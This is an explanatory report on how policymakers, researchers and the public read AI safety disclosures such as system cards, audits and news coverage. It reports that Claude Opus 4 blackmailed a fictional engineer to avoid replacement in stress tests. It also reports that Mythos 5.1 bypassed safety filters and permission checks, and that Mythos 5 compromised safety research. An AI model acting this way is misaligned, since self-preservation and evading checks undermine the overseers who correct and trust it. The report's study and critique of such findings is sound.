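# How policymakers, researchers and the public read the same AI safety disclosure

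## Safety disclosures, their channels and their readers

AI companies regularly publish warnings about their own products, and readers take very different things from the same words. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the public faced no immediate threat. Cryptographers could check almost nothing because the companies named no algorithm. US officials, who had heard first, were already urging a faster move to newer encryption. Bitcoin owners wanted to know whether their coins were safe, but the companies did not say.

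A safety disclosure is any statement by an AI company or its staff about the dangers, failures or safeguards of its systems. Its channel is the form in which it appears. Most disclosures use one of seven channels. The table shows what is typical of each, though individual documents vary a good deal.

| Channel | Who writes it | Length | Who checks it | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The company's research and safety teams | Over 200 pages at Anthropic, much less at some companies | Mostly colleagues, with outside testers for some parts | Researchers, regulators, large customers |
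| Risk report | The company's safety staff | Tens of pages or more | Colleagues, sometimes outside reviewers | Regulators, researchers, the company's own board |
| Research paper | Company researchers, often with academics | 10 to 100 pages | Peer reviewers, if the researchers submit it | Other researchers |
| Blog post | Product, communications and research staff | One to a few thousand words | Colleagues and lawyers | Customers, journalists, the public |
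| Staff post on X | One employee | A few sentences | Usually nobody | Followers, journalists |
| Incident report | The company, or an outside investigator | A page to a short book | Varies; sometimes an independent evaluator | Security teams, regulators, journalists |
| Testimony | An executive, with policy staff and lawyers | A few prepared pages, then questions | Legislators, on the spot | Legislators and the press |

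### From the system card to the post on X

The system card is the fullest of these disclosures, though the term's meaning has changed. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), described it as an account of how a whole AI system performs a task, such as how it computes a ranking step by step, while a model card covered a single model. That distinction has mostly disappeared. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a system card as a description of an AI system's properties and risk profile, and "model card" is often another name for the same document.

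Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, is 212 pages long. Its summary takes up about four pages. Nearly fifty pages cover alignment, roughly whether the model does what people intend, and another forty cover what the model can do. The last section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, published sixteen months earlier, starts on page 124.

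Anthropic ran most of the tests in the September card itself and brought in outsiders for some, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The 2025 card describes the internal procedure. One team tests for dangerous abilities and writes up the results, a second team criticises the write-up, and both documents go to the chief executive and a designated safety officer, who decide which safeguards the model needs. So the main check on a system card comes from the writers' colleagues. Some mistakes get through. One day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model and corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group. Corrections to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 followed within two days. Anthropic left wrong test figures in the 2025 card until September of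 that year, although it had published the right ones elsewhere in August. Most of these errors were small, and blog posts usually come without a public list of corrections.

A system card comes out with each new model. Anthropic's risk reports cover all of its models and appear on their own schedule. The August 2026 report describes the situation as of July 15, and the public copy is redacted. Only research papers have an established outside check, peer review, though companies often post papers without waiting for it.

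Launch posts reach far more people, but they are written to announce a product. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) covers software migrations, the physics of black holes, a formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and prices before it turns to safety. For the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic gave the main alignment result one paragraph, which said that misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of a previous model, and left the details to the system card. That is reasonable for a launch post, but people who never open the card see only that paragraph.

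A post on X can go out without review by colleagues or lawyers. During the encryption scare, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote on X that people should assume the problem might affect every system using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two standard methods. Someone asked whether RSA-2048, a common form of RSA, had been broken. Prince replied that there were worse things than that and later deleted the reply, according to *刚刚，OpenAI和Anthropic罕见联手声明* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Prince does not work for an AI lab, so his posts fall outside the definition above, but posts by lab staff spread in the same way.

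Incident reports and testimony respond to someone else's demand for an explanation. An incident report describes something that went wrong outside a planned test, so customers, victims or the police may already know part of the story. Testimony is the only channel in which the audience can interrupt the speaker.

It is unclear whom the long documents are for. The organisations that sent comments to NTIA had a wide range of readers in mind, including experts (the Association for Computing Machinery), regulators opening an investigation (Mozilla), prospective users (the AI platform Hugging Face) and the "average person" (the US Chamber of Commerce). Researchers at Berkeley thought long cards were very important but "not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities". In response, NTIA proposed publishing at several levels of depth. In its Preparedness Framework, quoted in *Evaluating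 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promises to release test results to help public awareness, but keeps the right to redact or summarise them.

### What each audience needs

Researchers want methods they can check, including the exact prompts, the model's settings, the number of trials and, ideally, a statement, made before testing, of what result would count as dangerous. They seldom get all of this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published test results and found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

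More data would not satisfy every technical reader. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews each new Anthropic card at length. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he agreed from the biology results that the model probably fell short of the company's higher danger threshold, but he asked for a rule stating what score would have crossed it. He also rejected Anthropic's decision that the model did not trigger its threshold for automated research, pointing to METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Two months earlier, in the previous model's card, Anthropic had given the absence of a sustained doubling as one reason for the same decision. To follow this dispute, a reader needs to know the threshold, the estimate and the range around it.

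Policymakers want a basis for a decision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the engineers and auditors who examine a safety argument from the executive, in a company or a regulator, who has to make the decision. The executive needs both the claim and a measure of how far to rely on it. The paper compares this to a weather forecast, where the claim is that tomorrow will be sunny and the confidence in it is 95%, because the forecaster's predictions of sun have come true 19 times out of 20.

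Confidence of that sort is hard to achieve. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety argument with seven independent parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. An official who sees only the conclusion, "this system does not pose unacceptable risk", cannot tell whether the parts are that solid. Many officials could not judge the parts even if they saw them. Barrett and colleagues describe a shortage of technical staff in several governments, and cite a figure of under 1% for the share of new American AI PhDs who go into government work.

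Often only a single sentence of a disclosure is useful to an official. In the summary of its September card, Anthropic wrote that it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents had made it less certain. A legislator might reasonably care more about that change than about the fifty pages on alignment, and would then want to know how much risk "low" means and what the company would do if the rating rose again.

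The public mostly wants to know whether to worry, and then whether to do anything. The encryption statement's assurance that there was no immediate threat to the public answered this well enough for most people. It was less useful to bitcoin owners, because the companies did not disclose whether the weaknesses extended to elliptic-curve mathematics. Bitcoin relies on this mathematics to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, as the newsletter The Rupture Brief pointed out in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

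These audiences overlap. Some congressional staff have technical degrees, and a machine-learning researcher reads about virology much as a member of the public would. Reuel and colleagues interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff, then built one view of their database for research readers and another for policy readers. A finer division would probably be too hard to maintain.

### Noticing, understanding, trusting and acting

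People who say that a warning "landed" or "failed" may be referring to whether readers noticed it, understood it, trusted it or acted on it. These four outcomes need to be measured separately.

Noticing a disclosure is the easiest response to measure. Researchers can count news stories, downloads or mentions in the Congressional Record, or ask people what they have heard about. Counts miss people who read the disclosure but said nothing about it. Surveys can overcount, because some respondents will claim to have heard of anything. Researchers can find out how many do this by including an invented event in the survey.

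Testing whether readers understand a disclosure requires questions with right answers. In the September card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with those checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored. That figure comes from Anthropic's own everyday use of the model. A conditional rate, which measures how often a behaviour occurs within a given test set-up, can be far higher for the same behaviour because testers often build the set-up to provoke it. Asking readers which kind of rate Anthropic reported would quickly show whether they had understood the figure.

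Legibility is how far a reader without technical training can work out what a disclosure means and what follows from it. It is a property of the text, and some texts are very hard to understand. On December 2 the US National Security Agency wrote of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day the agency and two other federal bodies jointly reported no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true, since a threat can be significant for secret government traffic without being immediate for everyone else. But The Rupture Brief noted that Reuters could not at first reconcile the two notices, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

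Trust in a disclosure can be measured by how much it changes people's beliefs. The cleanest method is to ask people how likely they think a danger is, show some of them the disclosure, and then ask everyone again. Ratings of how much people trust a company are easier to collect and more common, but a general opinion of a company may not predict whether someone believes a particular claim.

Action leaves records, such as bills, votes, purchases and prices, but it is hard to trace back to a cause. 爱范儿 reports that Bitcoin fell from nearly $60,000 at Tuesday's close to about $40,000 early on Saturday, on rumours that AI had found a way to break the internet's encryption. The two companies published their statement only after the fall, so traders acted on a disclosure they could not yet have read or understood. A price movement is therefore weak evidence about any of the earlier steps.

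### Source credibility

Source credibility is a reader's judgement of whether a speaker knows the truth and is willing to tell it. The company that built an unreleased AI model has tested it more thoroughly than anyone else, but it also has the largest financial stake in what people think of it. That stake can give the company reason to play down a risk or to publicise it, because a warning can bring regulation and frighten customers but can also advertise how powerful the product is. An academic critic may have less at stake but also much less access.

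A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much this matters. Two readers both think there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. Then a lab issues a warning. Both think the lab would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real. If it were not, the trusting reader thinks the lab would still warn with probability 0.2. The suspicious reader puts this at 0.8, believing that warnings also help the lab sell its products.

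Bayes' rule gives the probability that the danger is real, given the warning:

P(real | warning) = (0.1 × P(warning | real)) / (0.1 × P(warning | real) + 0.9 × P(warning | not real))

The trusting reader's estimate rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or 33%, more than triple what it was. The suspicious reader's estimate barely changes, at 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72), or 11%. The results differ even though both readers noticed the same warning, understood it equally well and reasoned without error.

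How far a warning changes a reader's estimate of the danger depends on the ratio between the probability of a warning if the danger is real and its probability if it is not. This ratio is 4.5 for the trusting reader and 1.125 for the suspicious one. A ratio of 1 means that the warning carries no information. Dishonesty can reduce the ratio to 1, and so can ignorance, because a sincere lab that cannot tell real dangers from imaginary ones will warn equally often in both cases. Better tests help with ignorance, but a reader who doubts the lab's motives needs to hear from someone who does not share them. Suppose an independent evaluator confirms the danger, and the suspicious reader thinks the evaluator would do so with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. If the evaluator's mistakes are unrelated to the lab's, the suspicious reader's estimate that the danger is real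 rises from 11% to 36%. A second warning from the same lab, with the same commercial motive, would raise it very little.

Readers also learn from a lab's silence. If the lab had not warned, the trusting reader's estimate would have fallen from 10% to about 1%, and the suspicious reader's only to about 5%. People who trust a lab's warnings should also be more reassured by its silence, which is a risk if the lab is silent because it has not looked for problems.

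The final belief alone does not show how much a reader trusts the lab. Someone who trusts the lab as much as the trusting reader but started at 1% ends at about 4%, below the suspicious reader. In a survey that recorded only final beliefs, that person would appear to be the most distrustful of the three.

Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on its cost as well as on how likely the reader thinks the danger is. Suppose a precaution would remove the danger entirely and costs 5% of the loss it would prevent. It is worth taking whether the probability of that loss is 11% or 33%, so the two readers can vote for the same bill while disagreeing completely about the lab. If it costs 20% of the loss, only the trusting reader, who puts the probability at 33%, should want it.

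## Studies of lab safety reports and of the officials who use them

Readers who distrust a lab can check some of its claims themselves, without waiting for an independent evaluator. Researchers have begun to measure how many claims outsiders can check by examining public AI documents claim by claim. Other researchers have asked regulators, advocates and government evaluators how they use these documents.

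### How many claims can an outsider check?

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, which appeared at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, is the largest count so far. It rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards and 24 evaluation reports, using a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy. About 157 of the claims (38.1%) were well supported, 41.8% were in the middle category and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims had weaker support than the rest, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

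Mahule used bootstrapping, which redraws the sample many times to see how much the result varies, to put the overall figure between 33.5% and 42.8%. Treating the 412 claims as independent draws gives almost exactly the same range, since 1.96 × √(0.381 × 0.619 / 412) is about 0.047. But the claims came from only 92 documents, and claims in the same document probably resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is likely to be larger. The range also doesn't account for disagreement among raters about what "well supported" means.

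The bigger problem is the choice of documents. The model cards came from Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model and write a card for it. The evaluation reports came from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford project that runs standard tests on other people's models. Neither group includes the long system cards that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish with their leading models, so the 38.1% does not describe those. It is hard to say whether the figure would be higher or lower for system cards. A frontier lab has room in 200 pages to explain its methods, which most Hugging Face authors do not try to do. But anyone can download a model from Hugging Face and rerun a test on it, whereas many of the labs' most important claims concern models, test questions and monitoring data that the labs do not release.

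A smaller audit, Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, comes closer to the frontier labs. Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and checked whether an outsider could validate each one using only what the developer had released with it. About 13 of them, or 21%, passed. Claims usually failed because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or outsiders lacked access to what the developer had used to run it. This standard is stricter than Mahule's, because a lab can support a claim well by describing a careful internal test and an outsider may still be unable to verify the claim. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and with 61 claims the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

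Safety reports sometimes don't identify the exact version of the model that was tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) uses the forty-page system card for GPT-5, one of the best-documented models in its sample, as its worked example. OpenAI reported safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, which are names for families of models. Developers who build on GPT-5 can choose among dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI did not state in the card which snapshot it had tested. An auditor who reran the tests and got a worse score could not tell whether OpenAI's figures were wrong or the two tests had used different snapshots.

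Developers also leave out more of the detail needed to repeat a test than outsiders do. Reuel and colleagues found 180 combinations of model and benchmark (a standard test) for which both the developer and someone else had published results. The outsiders had recorded, on average, 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers had recorded none. For 98.2% of all combinations, only one party had published results. Where several organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of 181 cases. Safety benchmarks compare relatively well, since developers are seldom the only ones to report on them. But these are public benchmarks, and much of the alarming material in a system card comes from tests that only the developer runs.

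*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the best-known score for openness, rates AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. It records whether a company published something, so a company could score well with a document that no official could follow. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and computing power the weakest areas. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. An unknown part of the overall fall comes from harder questions and new entrants, because the 2025 index used criteria revised for the first time since 2023 and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

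### The CAISS comparison

Researchers at the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They did not test the models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises their findings.

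Outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because some depended on its own testing software or unpublished methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot select. Reports from OpenAI and Google had similar gaps. Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data and inflate its scores. However, it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination that it used to give.

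When CAISS published, checking was impossible because Anthropic had shut down the two models for everyone. It did so to comply with a US government ban on their use by foreign nationals, imposed on national security grounds.

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 discloses several safety regressions, but Simula's researchers object that it does so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning that it worked against attempts to test and evaluate its own behaviour. Its defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, were also weaker, and it handled users at risk of self-harm less well. The researchers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

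Anthropic's launch post reported low misalignment, which does not contradict the institute's figure. The post relied on an automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour, while the institute's figure came from separate tests of one kind. The post did not mention the sevenfold increase, so an official who relied on it would have missed the increase without misunderstanding what the post said.

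Simula's article has a similar fault. It gives the factor of seven without the underlying rates, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% is very different from a rise from 10% to 70%. Either set of rates would also be conditional on the situations the institute's testers set up.

Few people are likely to find such things on their own. The card is 319 pages long, and even Mowshowitz admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) to skipping or skimming parts that had not changed much since the previous cards. That is a sensible way to save time if the company makes the changes obvious. Anthropic did better in September, when it put its less favourable risk rating in the card's summary.

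Readers also get little help in judging the outside tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes system cards that mention outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods, and cites analyses that found the quality of such reporting was declining. Some evaluators, including METR, publish more detail themselves, which helps readers who know to look for it.

### What regulators and advocates want from the documents

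Counting claims does not show whether officials care about them. *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who work on AI policy and advocacy. Thirteen were in civil society organisations. The other six were in a "law/regulation" group, but all were attorneys, some of them also researchers, so calling them "regulators" slightly overstates their role. Sixteen of the 19 lived in the United States.

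Each session lasted an hour and had three parts. First, participants imagined a magic paper that would answer any question about an AI system, and listed what they would ask it. Then they chose a real type of document from a list that included Google's model cards, Microsoft's Transparency Notes and Meta's system cards, and thought aloud while reading a completed example. Finally, they discussed hypothetical scenarios and what would make companies more accountable. The second part is the most valuable because people are better at reacting to a document in front of them than at describing how they read in general.

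The participants thought the documents worth having, but their complaints were severe. Kawakami and colleagues sorted these into four barriers:

- **The public comes second.** Companies wrote mainly for technical readers and left out what affected people would need. One attorney, reading a model card for face recognition, objected that it "divorces the conversation from the uses of the model". A civil society researcher, commenting on cards that treated accuracy as the main issue, remarked that "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better".
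- **Companies choose what to show.** They can publish documents about safe, finished systems and stay silent about the ones that most need outside scrutiny. Their lawyers have reason to encourage this, because admitting knowledge of a harm can create liability.
- **Transparency replaces action.** One researcher called data transparency "the least controversial thing" that policymakers and civil society could ask for, and was unsure what anyone then did with it.
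- **Users get the blame.** Several participants read the Transparency Notes as a way of making customers responsible for problems that the company had created.

Very little of this criticism is about clarity. An attorney who read Microsoft's note on software that detects emotion in text found the listed limitations clear enough, but thought they were so serious that disclosing them could not justify selling the product. A clearer note would probably have made the attorney angrier. Another participant suspected that Meta had picked the most harmless examples of the rules that rank posts on Instagram, and wanted "the full list of rules" instead.

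These readers often asked for information that companies do not treat as technical. They wanted to know who had decided that there was a problem for AI to solve, what staff had to achieve to get promoted, and how much the company had paid the people who labelled its data. Researchers who ask for prompts and model settings want quite different information.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) uses the term "impact gap" for the distance between disclosed information and any real change in developers' practices or public understanding. It also describes a specification gap, where the required disclosures do not serve the stated goal, and an enforcement gap, where nobody makes companies comply. Better writing could help the public understand disclosures, but it would not improve enforcement.

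People who want to use a model have different complaints from those who want to police its maker. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) showed standard and interactive cards to 10 experts and then to analysts without machine-learning training, 30 people in all. Jargon was a frequent problem. One policy researcher thought the standard card "fantastic for an engineer" but was unsure that it met a client's needs, and said the technical meanings of "precision", "recall" and "accuracy" would confuse a layperson. An AI ethics lead in the expert group wanted the card to go beyond definitions and explain how to interpret the results and why they mattered. The study used a small program that detects sentiment in text. A system card for a frontier model is much harder to understand, so the need for guidance has presumably grown.

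### The interviews behind Evaluation Cards

The most recent interviews are by Reuel and colleagues, who conducted them between February and April 2026 while building their database, Evaluation Cards. Their paper reports 12 interviews in the main text but 10 in the abstract, and its table of participants has 12 entries. According to the table, three participants ran or led evaluations at government agencies, one was a policy assistant in the EU, and one headed policy at a nonprofit. The other seven had technical roles, six of them in industry. None worked for the US Congress, but there is a separate public record from congressional staff.

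The interviewers asked participants what they were trying to decide when they looked at test results, what background information they needed at minimum, and what was usually missing. They also asked whether participants ever had to judge the quality of a test itself. Participants then tried the tool while thinking aloud.

Nearly all the technical evaluators and most of the policy participants wanted to know whether anyone could repeat a test, and people in both groups worried about comparing scores from different set-ups. Every policy participant cared about who had reported a result, especially whether it was the developer. Missing context was also mainly a policy concern, perhaps because engineers can often guess what a test involved. All the policy participants said policymakers needed clear takeaways, since they have little time to assemble technical details themselves.

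Agreement among five officials is only limited evidence of what such officials care about in general. If only 55% of them cared who had reported a score, five chosen at random would still all mention it about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). These five were not chosen at random, since Reuel and colleagues recruited through their own networks, and they acknowledge that they may have missed critics. Almost everyone they recruited already read AI test results regularly, which is probably untrue of most legislators.

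Small samples are better at showing that a concern exists than at measuring how common it is. If one in ten people in a field has a particular worry, 19 interviews with randomly chosen people will turn it up at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86%. This is why the 2024 study's list of barriers is more useful than any percentage calculated from it. But Kawakami and colleagues found some participants through other participants, and acquaintances tend to share blind spots. They were hearing no new themes by the end, which could mean that they had found all the main concerns or only those of one circle of people.

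The 2024 team worked at Microsoft, and some of the people they approached refused on moral grounds to take part in research funded by a technology company. The team suspected that this made their sample too friendly to industry. But they also looked for participants in organisations that investigate harm from AI, which would have biased the sample in the opposite direction. There is no good way to tell which effect was larger.

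### One record, two reader modes

Reuel and colleagues designed the display of their database around these interviews. For example, three organisations have published scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% (LLM Stats) to 98.9% (Artificial Analysis).

1. **Collecting.** The software gathers published scores from leaderboards, testing programs and volunteers. It adds a description of each benchmark, which a language model has compiled from the benchmark's own paper and web pages.
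2. **Matching names.** Different sources may call the same model "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", so the software has to work out which entries belong together. In a check of 200 entries of each type, it was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks.
3. **Looking for problems.** For an ordinary test, the software checks whether the source recorded two settings: temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. If either is missing, it flags the result as hard to repeat. It also flags scores that differ by more than 5% of the scale. For MATH-500 the difference is (98.9 − 84.7) / 100, or 14.2%, well over the limit.
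4. **Displaying the result.** The reader sees the summary mode first and can switch to the research mode. Both draw on the same record and differ only in what they show, shorten or rephrase.

The table gives examples of the wording in each mode.

| What the software has found | Research mode | Summary mode |
|---|---|---|
| Settings are missing | A list of the missing settings | "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." |
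| Scores disagree | "Scores diverge by 0.07 across different setups: Temperature, Shot Count" | A warning in ordinary sentences, without the list of settings |
| How to read the score | The type of score, its range and details of any AI judge | "Higher scores rank higher" |

For an official, this is an improvement on a bare score. One policy participant called the time the cards saved "huge". Because both modes use the same record, an official's technical adviser can look up the basis for a warning.

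The first row of the table also shows how easily a translation goes wrong, because its summary is short and clear but somewhat misleading. Under the paper's formal definition, the warning about repeatability for an ordinary test depends on temperature and answer length, not on how the testers prompted the model. A policymaker who reads that the prompting "is not documented" might reasonably suspect that the company is hiding its questions, while a researcher would see at once that only a routine setting is missing.

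Better display also has limits. Reuel and colleagues do not judge whether a score is good enough for a given use, because that depends on the law and the setting, but this is often the main question for an official with a decision to make. The database covers benchmark results for language models, so it would not have helped anyone find the account of Mythos 5 compromising safety research.

The team itself worries about safetywashing, in which a developer presents complete paperwork as evidence of a safe product. Their completeness score counts how many of 28 fields have an entry, so a sloppy test with full documentation would score well. They have tried to discourage this misreading by not awarding grades or setting a pass mark. But the tool still displays the score, and people are used to treating scores as grades.

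### Plain-language cards and one-page safety cases

Another approach is to write a separate document for officials. Brooks, Huang and Mace, in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, propose that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write a template for a short, plain-language card. Federal agencies would adapt the template to their own needs, and companies would adopt it voluntarily, encouraged by public recognition from NIST. The card would include the usual information about data, performance and known risks. It would also cover the model's likely effects on society and how it compares with foreign competitors, which engineers rarely write about.

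One objection to the proposal is that simplifying a document removes its caveats, and the proposal's own example gives this some support. Brooks and colleagues quote part of Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 and rewrite it. Meta's version uses many terms, such as "auto-regressive" and "supervised fine-tuning", that few legislators would understand. The rewrite explains that the model learns relationships between pieces of text and uses them to predict the next words.

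The plain version omits two of Meta's figures, about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of training data and more than 25 million artificial examples, but most officials don't need them. A more serious omission is that it still mentions human feedback but leaves out Meta's explanation that the feedback was meant to make the model more helpful and safer. This was the passage's only reference to safety. The plain version also adds a claim that Meta's passage did not make, that no humans manually monitor the training of the base model.

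Brooks and colleagues concede that their version would not be enough for AI researchers, but they think it gives officials enough to ask follow-up questions. That seems right, though officials would find it difficult to ask about something the summary leaves out.

Long technical cards lose caveats too, which is a good reply to the objection that short, plain summaries do. In 2023 a researcher found child sexual abuse material in a public collection of 400 million captioned images from the nonprofit LAION. The card for a popular model trained on LAION data warns that the data may include disturbing content and says that filtering strongly reduces the chance of seeing it. When LAION checked its filter on 3,000 images and captions, the filter correctly tagged only 4 of the 12 harmful ones. The card omits that result, though any reader, technical or not, would have understood it.

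Length is a poor guide to whether a document keeps the important caveats. A short one can keep them if its writer has decided in advance what a summary must contain. Barrett and colleagues suggest how to do this for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. They want the executive who approves or stops a model to see a diagram with at least four separate ratings, for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of agreement among experts and the numerical confidence in the conclusion. In their example the numerical confidence is low, and they expect the executive to ask why, which is much better than never learning that there was any doubt.

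They also want the terms in the main claim defined. "Unacceptable risk" might mean that the probability of losses above some number of billions of dollars exceeds a stated percentage. The evaluator could sign a statement listing the doubts they had explored and the evidence that would prove their conclusion wrong. A signed statement gives the decision-maker a particular person to question, which a diagram does not.

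A more debatable recommendation from Barrett and colleagues is to state the chance that an AI system will cause harm rather than the chance that it won't. Patients are more willing to take a drug when they hear that it has a 90% chance of causing no side effects than when they hear that it has a 10% chance of causing some. Barrett and colleagues prefer the negative wording for AI risks because the positive wording may encourage people to take chances. But this also steers the decision, and a company's critics would object if it chose the wording that produced the answer it preferred. A report could include both versions by adding one sentence.

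They mention a "safety-case on a page" for officials with very little time, and warn that it must stay true to the original argument while emphasising what matters to the particular reader. These aims can conflict. A regulator deciding on a release needs the weakest part of the argument near the top of the page, but a company seeking approval has little reason to put it there.

Officials could also learn to question the original documents. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests that policymakers ask what exactly someone is claiming, what they actually tested, and what evidence connects the test to the claim. For example, Anthropic stated that misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 is low, based on an automated assessment. The third question is then whether behaviour in that assessment predicts behaviour in ordinary use. A legislator with no technical training could ask an executive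 this at a hearing, but would find it harder to judge the answer.

No one yet knows whether any of these formats works. Barrett and colleagues recommend randomised trials with different groups of readers, and would keep a format's designers out of the feedback rounds. They have not yet run such a trial on their own diagram. Reuel and colleagues plan further studies with users. Researchers can directly measure what readers lose with a summary by running experiments with short and long cards, and a first experiment for policymakers need not be expensive. Researchers could give some legislative staff Meta's paragraph about Llama and others the plain version, then ask both groups what the human feedback was for.

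## News coverage: the Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

News coverage of a finding can also leave out the caveats in the system card. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose an engineer's affair. The description took up three paragraphs on page 28 of the card. Reporters were still writing about the test a year later, and it came up in a House hearing.

### The page in the system card

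The blackmail test was a stress test, which puts a model in an artificial and extreme situation to see whether it will misbehave. Anthropic had Claude act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails to read. The emails implied that the company would soon replace Claude with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, to tell Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

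Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs in the version of this scenario where the emails described the new system as more capable but with the same values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Anthropic did not give that rate, or the number of runs behind the 84%.

The caveats were on the same page as the blackmail result or a few pages earlier. The testers had designed the scenario so that Claude could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models, and saw no sign of them in ordinary use. It did not consider them a major new risk.

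"Rare" and "84%" appear four pages apart and are consistent, though a reader might suspect a mistake. The testers had to work hard to build a situation in which Claude would blackmail anyone, but Claude usually resorted to blackmail in that situation.

A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* gave a fuller account and extended the test to 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. Fortune (2025) listed these rates for each model. The 96% rate for Claude comes from a harsher version of the test than the 84% rate. In the harsher version, Claude was also ordered to serve American interests, and the company was turning away from that goal.

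### The first reports

Journalists found the passage almost at once. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* first uses the word "fictional" in its seventh paragraph, which describes "fictional emails about its creators". A reader could easily conclude that the emails were invented but the engineer was a real person at Anthropic. Axios also didn't mention that the testers had closed off every other option.

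Fortune's headline, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, was at least as alarming, but the article was more careful (Nolan, 2025). Its summary mentioned a "fictional test", and by the third paragraph readers knew that Claude had only two real choices. Quartz had the most theatrical opening, lines spoken by HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but its account was one of the more accurate. It described the fictional company in the fourth paragraph and quoted Anthropic's own sentence about the lack of other options.

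These three reports described the blackmail as happening "often", "in most of these scenarios" or "on multiple occasions", and none gave the 84% figure.

Technical readers reacted differently to the same document. Three days after the release, the programmer Simon Willison blogged his notes on the card. He quoted the blackmail passage at length, including the 84% figure, and recommended the document to anyone who enjoys hard science fiction. A table on prompt injection worried him more. Claude Opus 4 resisted 89% of these attacks with its safeguards on, and Willison wrote that in application security "99% is a failing grade".

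His priorities make sense. The blackmail test depends on an unlikely combination of emails that few people have any reason to arrange. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page creates the dangerous situation deliberately, and can do so thousands of times. A failure rate measured under attack therefore reflects what a victim will face much better than the blackmail rate does.

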